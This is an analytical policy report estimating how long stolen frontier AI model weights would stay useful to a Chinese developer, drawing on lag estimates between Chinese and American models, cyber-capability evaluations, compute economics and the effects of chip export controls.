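A Chinese developer that stole a leading American model on its release day would probably get 2 to 8 months of use from it before its own models caught up. If it stole the model three months before release, it would get 5 to 11 months. Both ranges rest on rough assumptions about how far Chinese models trail American ones and how quickly the developer could start using the stolen weights. These limits would not apply to a developer that could steal each new model as it appeared.

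### Measures of the lag

Most testers measure the lag by finding an older American model with similar scores to a new Chinese or open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and AISI uses cyber tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a newer model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks.

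Two more recent estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists a cyber result for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates the overall lag. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* says former White House AI adviser David Sacks also gave a widely quoted figure, but mentions no measurement behind it.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
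|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five fields | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Sacks, in Axios | June 2026 | China and the United States | 6 to 9 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
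| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | China and the United States | 6 to 7 |

Several of these estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The difference probably matters little, since *How far behind are open models* reached almost the same result using only Chinese open models.

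It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found open models had been 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so they have gained ground on its tests. But Epoch AI put the overall lag at only three months in October 2025, and *How far behind are open models* found the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

### Why the measures differ

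Chinese models come closer to US models on tests whose questions are public. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI's tests put it about level with GPT-5, then eight months old. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, one point below Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

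A likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on public test questions or very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap on real work is larger than even private tests show, but describes this as speculation. It adds that measured gaps may also be overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose faulty software can lower the scores. Such faults cannot easily explain the eight-month gap CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4-Pro itself and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result.

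Small differences in score can also change the estimate by months. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). K2.6 was therefore five months behind the better Gemini 3 Pro, or eight months behind the slightly worse GPT-5. Similarly, Epoch AI equates its average gap of 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart, although its average lag is only four months.

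The lag also varies by skill. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, claims that Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model in July. In the magazine's own test, seven Chinese and American models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most got full marks for function, so the task was too easy to show which model is best.

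K3 fell behind the leading American models on harder tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which gives a model a flawed version of part of the Chrome browser, along with the fix, and requires it to build an attack. The leading American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, but K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned from Claude's answers, which leave out advanced cyber attacks because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, stolen weights would keep their advantage longest in the skills that American companies withhold from customers.

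### Models that developers have not released

Comparisons of published models leave out models that developers are still testing. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic had put it on general sale. Axios reported that in late June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A thief who took Mythos Preview in March could therefore have had it for about three months before ordinary customers could buy a model of its class from Anthropic.

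Other companies' models were closer to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and CAISI found it did about as well on two of the three tests below. The scores are percentages, and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39 | 71 | 66 |
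| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 21 | 41 | 57 |

Mythos Preview also shows why past lags do not reliably predict future ones. The length of the advantage from stolen weights depends on how long Chinese developers would otherwise take to match today's best American model, but most published estimates give the age of the American model that Chinese developers have just matched. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

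So far, Chinese models seem to have only partly matched Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, five fewer than the first version of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, and from this UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. But in *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to build a model as good as Mythos. A theft in March might therefore have given an advantage for about four months in simple intrusions, but could still have been useful after eight months for the hardest work.

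Chinese developers may also have better models than they publish. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". There is no public evidence of such a model. But if a Chinese company normally keeps its models private for three months, its best private model would be three months ahead of its published one, cancelling the benefit of stealing an American model three months before its release.

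### How many months of use?

The useful life of a stolen model is roughly the lag, plus any time between the theft and the model's release, minus the time needed to set it up. The table uses an assumed lag of four to nine months, which covers most of the estimates above, and an assumed set-up time of one to two months on Huawei's chips. The figures are in months, and the result is an illustration, not a forecast.

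| | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between American and Chinese models | 4 | 9 |
| Set-up time | −2 | −1 |
| **Useful life, if stolen on release day** | **2** | **8** |
| Extra time, if stolen three months before release | +3 | +3 |
| **Useful life, if stolen before release** | **5** | **11** |

Each month between a model's release and its theft shortens the advantage by a month. A model stolen three months after release would be useful for at most five months, and might be out of date before the thief got it working.

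The advantage would also shrink during those months as the thief's own models improved. Suppose it falls in a straight line and reaches zero after T months. If set-up takes the first S months, the share of the total advantage that the thief can still use is

Share = ((T − S) / T)².

In the shortest pre-release case, T is 7 and S is 2, so the thief loses less than a third of the time but gets only 51% of the total advantage. In the longest case, T is 12 and S is 1, and the thief gets 84%. Months saved during set-up are therefore worth more than the same number of months at the end. Real progress comes in jumps, and a single new Chinese model could remove most of the advantage in a day.

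### What would shorten or extend it?

The victim's next model would reduce the thief's advantage over everyone else, though its release alone would not narrow the stolen model's lead over the thief's own models. Defenders could use the newer model to find and fix the flaws that the stolen one can exploit. Chinese developers could also train on the newer model's answers to catch up with the stolen one sooner.

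ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if their developers could not learn from American work through distillation, published ideas and other routes. A model stolen on release day would then be useful for 11 to 13 months, assuming the same set-up time. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that limits on rented chips and distillation could widen the lag to nine months. According to the article, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a popular index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. However, the index's publisher had recently changed its tests in ways that lowered the Chinese models' position, so slower progress does not explain the whole gap.

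Longer delays before release would have a similar effect. If American companies tested finished models for six extra months before selling them, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from the models' answers, but a thief with access to the developer's servers would not. Weights stolen at the start of the delay would be useful for up to six months longer.

If the victim discovered the theft, better security could prevent another one but would not recover the copy already in China. Banerjee says attackers might have only "one chance", but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. A thief with one chance would get 5 to 11 months of use in total, while one who stole an unreleased model every year would have an advantage for 5 to 11 months of each year. A thief with lasting access to the victim's servers could replace each stolen model before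 the thief's own models caught up with it.

A thief with one chance also has to choose the right model. OpenAI released a new general model about every two months between August 2025 and April 2026, but not every release was an improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than GPT-5 had scored three months earlier. Stealing GPT-5.1 would have used up the chance for almost no benefit, but a thief who waited for a model like Mythos Preview would have risked losing access.

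A developer that stole the weights could make its advantage last longer by training the stolen model further or using it to speed up research on its own models. By the time it would have matched the original stolen model without the theft, it might have a better one. But this work takes chips and engineers away from its own next model. If that model arrived three months late as a result, the stolen model would seem to stay useful for longer, even though the developer gained nothing from the delay. The advantage should therefore be measured against the models the developer would have built without the theft.

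### Are the weights worth little if open models soon follow?

Every estimate in the table of lags is at least four months. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much to other countries, partly because they add little if open-weight models are "just a couple months behind the frontier". He would be right about the weights of released models if the lag were two months, because setting them up would take at least one month and possibly both.

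For ordinary commercial work, his conclusion may hold even with a longer lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that uses AI agents to run other companies' operations, moved most of its work to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000, according to El Financiero. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, so he still thought the American model was better, but not by enough to justify the higher bill.

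The claim is weaker for tasks that Chinese models cannot do at all. Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how many months they trail American ones, and the same approach works for a stolen model. In July 2026, a stolen Mythos Preview would have given a thief little extra help in breaking into a small, poorly defended company, because Kimi K3 could sometimes do that already. It could have helped a great deal with taking full control of a well-protected browser, which K3 never achieved in 41 attempts.

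## Do chip controls make stolen weights more or less valuable?

Tighter chip controls make stolen weights more valuable for uses that need few chips, such as cyber operations. The controls slow the development of China's own models, so a stolen model stays ahead of them for longer, and the thief still has enough chips to run it. For a service with millions of users, tighter controls could make stolen weights more or less valuable, because the stolen model would have a bigger lead over China's own models but the thief would have fewer chips to run it on.

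### What the weights save a thief

In the 2024 interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, argues that weights are valuable because they combine everything expensive about making a model, including the compute, the training data and the developer's methods. Nevo cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which he calls "negligible".

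In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues instead that securing weights would matter less if models needed much more compute for each use. Suppose pre-training stays at about the level of GPT-4, and developers get better results by using 100 times as much compute on each task. Stolen weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year as chips and methods improve. The thief would still have to pay for the extra compute on every task, and at the scale of today's leading services, Ord expects that to cost much more than the training did.

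How far the two disagree depends mostly on how many tasks the thief has in mind. Ord gives a rough formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime:

Total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of tasks and I the number of tokens per task. He leaves out the constants. With six FLOP per weight for each training token and two for each token in use, use catches up with pre-training when d × I reaches three times D. Ord's rough figure for D is 10 trillion tokens, which gives the following results. The rates of use are invented.

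| Tokens per task | Tasks before use matches pre-training | Time to reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 billion | 60 days at 500 million tasks a day |
| 100,000 | 300 million | 14 hours at 500 million tasks a day |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 8 years at 100 tasks a day |

The middle row is Ord's scenario and supports his argument, since a mass service would use as much compute in a day as pre-training took. The last row uses AISI's token limit for each simulated cyber attack. An agency making 100 such attempts a day would save far more by skipping training than it would spend running the model, as Nevo argues. Ord makes a similar point, noting that someone with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the total cost changed much.

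In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage says he thinks it would cost AI developers too much to guard most of their know-how, because people carry it in their heads and can pass it on in a sentence or two. But know-how is useful only to someone with the hardware to apply it, and only through better weights or better use of them. Most AI hardware runs models rather than training them. He concludes that it matters who has the most capable weights, and that companies can protect them because the files are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly.

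His goal is to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them, and chip controls make that harder. He notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, more than the $700 million assumed earlier for a full training run. At that price, a company that could buy enough chips would do better to train its own model, but one that cannot get them might consider the theft worthwhile.

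### Has the added compute gone into use or into training?

Ord wrote soon after reports that bigger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, and his conclusion about weights depends on most of the added compute going into running models. Public evidence since then is patchy, but it suggests that a lot of compute has gone into both training models and running them.

Running models now takes more compute, since agents can process tens of millions of tokens on one task. But models have also kept growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5. Cursor's own further training accounted for 75 to 85% of the compute used to make its recent models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving customers and research, including training.

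Chinese developers have had to choose between using chips to train models and using them to serve users. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, for example by limiting the length of the documents it reads, so that more chips can go to training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. One company's decision during a shortage is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it shows that DeepSeek still expects training to be worthwhile.

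Much of this training is also inference, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task. Prime Intellect used 44 of its 60 servers just to generate these attempts. Ord treats inference during training and inference during use as separate cases with very different consequences.

His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. It began with a randomly initialised network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better moves than the network chose alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search program's choices, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, far above any human.

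Anyone who copied that network would get a professional-level player without having to run the millions of games used to train it. They would still need extra compute for the search that made it superhuman. Ord does not apply this example to theft, but it implies that inference during training makes weights more valuable, because they then contain the results of work that a thief would otherwise have to repeat. He is unsure how much repeated rounds of such training would improve language models. But ordinary reinforcement learning already stores some of the benefit of inference in the weights, so his argument for worrying less about theft is weaker than it would be if nearly all the new compute went into running trained models.

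### Multiplying the gap by the chips

For broad deployment, the gain from a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the thief's own and how many chips the thief can run it on. Multiplying the gap in months by the number of chips in millions of H100-equivalents gives a rough score. The inputs below are invented, though the smaller gaps are within the range of the lag estimates given earlier.

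| Controls | Gap in months | Chips in millions | Broad deployment (gap × chips) | Uses needing few chips (gap only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Tight | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Very tight | 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |

In these cases, tighter controls reduce the value of theft for broad deployment. The result reverses if tight controls leave 2 million chips instead of 1 million, because tightening would then raise the score from 12 to 18. Tightening raises the score whenever the gap grows by a larger factor than the number of chips shrinks. A cut from 3 million chips to 1 million would raise it only if the gap more than tripled, to over 12 months.

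The last column leaves out the chips because even half a million is far more than the few thousand a state would need for cyber operations, weapons research and selected intelligence work. Controls would have to remove nearly all of China's chips to limit these uses. Until then, they affect the value of theft only through the gap, and this effect makes theft more valuable.

In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) argues that China's motive for stealing AI is growing because the leading models have begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in cyber operations. He adds that China had no access to Anthropic's Mythos at the time, so it would have to steal the model to learn what the model could do. Without access, China also could not train on the model's answers to narrow the gap in capability. The main alternative to theft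 would be to build an equally good model, which requires the chips that the controls restrict.

### Chips freed from training

Theft could also free some of the chips that a company would otherwise have used to train a model of the same quality. The full training run assumed earlier takes 14.5 million H100-days. This table compares that with a company's total compute for a year.

| Company's H100-equivalents | Share of a year's compute taken by the run |
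|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 40% |
| 50,000 | 79% |

The fewer chips a company has, the larger the share of them that theft could free. If the company with 200,000 chips uses half to serve customers and half for the training run, cancelling the run could double the chips available for its service for 145 days. These extra chips count in the second part of the multiplication and partly offset the loss caused by the controls.

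The company would save less if it had planned a smaller run, as most Chinese developers probably would. It would also need many of the freed chips to train a successor, since its advantage would end within months. But engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that computing shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year, so even a few weeks of extra chip time could be valuable to them.

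### H200 sales, memory limits and rented chips

US policy on the H200 could have greatly increased China's supply of AI chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the January rule would allow Chinese companies to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make this year. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong in November.

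If Beijing let the H200s in, they would add a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China at the end of 2025. Stolen weights would then become more valuable for broad deployment unless the gap shrank by more than a quarter (for example, from 6.5 months to less than 4.9). Chinese developers could be running a stolen model on the new chips within weeks, but would need months to train better models of their own with them. More H200s would therefore probably make theft more valuable for broad deployment at first, and might make it less valuable later.

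They would make little difference to uses that need few chips, except by narrowing the gap. Several large Chinese internet companies had each already obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is more than four times what the three selective workloads described earlier would need together.

In December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang again argued to lawmakers against a complete ban on chip sales to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If he is right that a ban would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, China's loss of chips would be temporary. More Chinese chips would make a stolen model easier to deploy, but they would also help Chinese developers catch up with US developers without one.

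Limits on high-bandwidth memory have a different balance of effects, because a shortage of this memory slows inference in particular. The US government added these limits in December 2024, in a package of rules meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs this year, which have slower memory than the 950DT. With memory as fast as the 950DT's, these chips could together read 3 million terabytes per second instead of 1.2 million, but their H100-equivalent count would not increase.

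Looser memory limits would therefore probably raise the value of stolen weights for broad deployment by more than the usual chip counts suggest. They could also help Chinese developers train models. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times, after failing to train an earlier model on them. If that works, extra memory would both narrow the gap and make a stolen model easier to serve.

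The November rule on rented chips could raise or lower the score. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals made up roughly a fifth of China's AI compute that month. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate of about 30% from Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. The table assumes that the rule ended all of these rentals and that the lag grew from 6.5 months to the nine that Tom's Hardware considered possible. It counts the chips available before the rule as 1.

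| Share of usable chips lost | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 6.5 × 1 = 6.5 | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 | +11% |
| 30% | 6.5 × 1 = 6.5 | 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 | −3% |
| None, because the thief uses only chips in China | 6.5 × 1 = 6.5 | 9 × 1 = 9 | +38% |

The last row is closest to the situation of a thief who wanted to keep the weights off foreign servers. But 38% is probably too high, because companies that lost their rented chips would move some of their own work to chips in China. The nine-month lag also includes the effect of limits on distillation. ChinaTalk calculates that each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. That delay is in obtaining chips, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in model quality to be smaller.

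The rule would hardly affect uses that need few chips, even if the thief rented them, because its threshold is about 750 H100s, enough for five copies of the example model on 128 chips each. But a thief could not avoid the rule simply by splitting a large service across many small rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that share workloads.

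Many Chinese companies had planned to depend on rented chips for years. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years. Companies that lose this access will look for other chips, and Tang and Tran warn that tighter cloud rules could lead them to buy more hardware, including through smuggling. That would help a thief by bringing more chips into China.

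### What the multiplication leaves out

The model assumes that each extra chip is worth as much as the one before, but a thief would use its first chips for the most valuable work. If value grew with the square root of the number of chips, four times as many chips would be worth only twice as much. The three original cases would then score 6.9, 9.0 and 8.5, instead of 12, 9 and 6. Tight controls would make theft more valuable than loose ones would, even for broad deployment.

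Months are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a four-month gap could include a new ability to break into well-protected systems or almost nothing useful. The gap should be measured with both models doing the same amount of work per task. Otherwise, it will include improvements that the thief could have had by letting its own model work for longer.

National chip totals may also be a poor guide to the gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one developer to match the American leaders. If it could, controls might greatly reduce China's chip total without widening the gap much, and would then make stolen weights less valuable for broad deployment.

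The scores also leave out the cost of a theft and its chance of success. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the commission that heard Lohn's testimony, believes China intends to steal the technology, build it, or both. If controls slow development, Chinese agencies may put more effort into stealing, and American developers would need better security to keep the risk of theft from rising.

The score measures what a theft would add, and controls also reduce what China has without one, so a higher score does not mean that controls help China. In the first example, loose controls and no theft would leave China running models four months behind the frontier on 3 million chips. Tight controls and a successful theft would leave it running a frontier model on 1 million. The 3 million chips would probably be better for most commercial work, but the stolen weights would be better for finding a flaw that only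 the frontier model can find.
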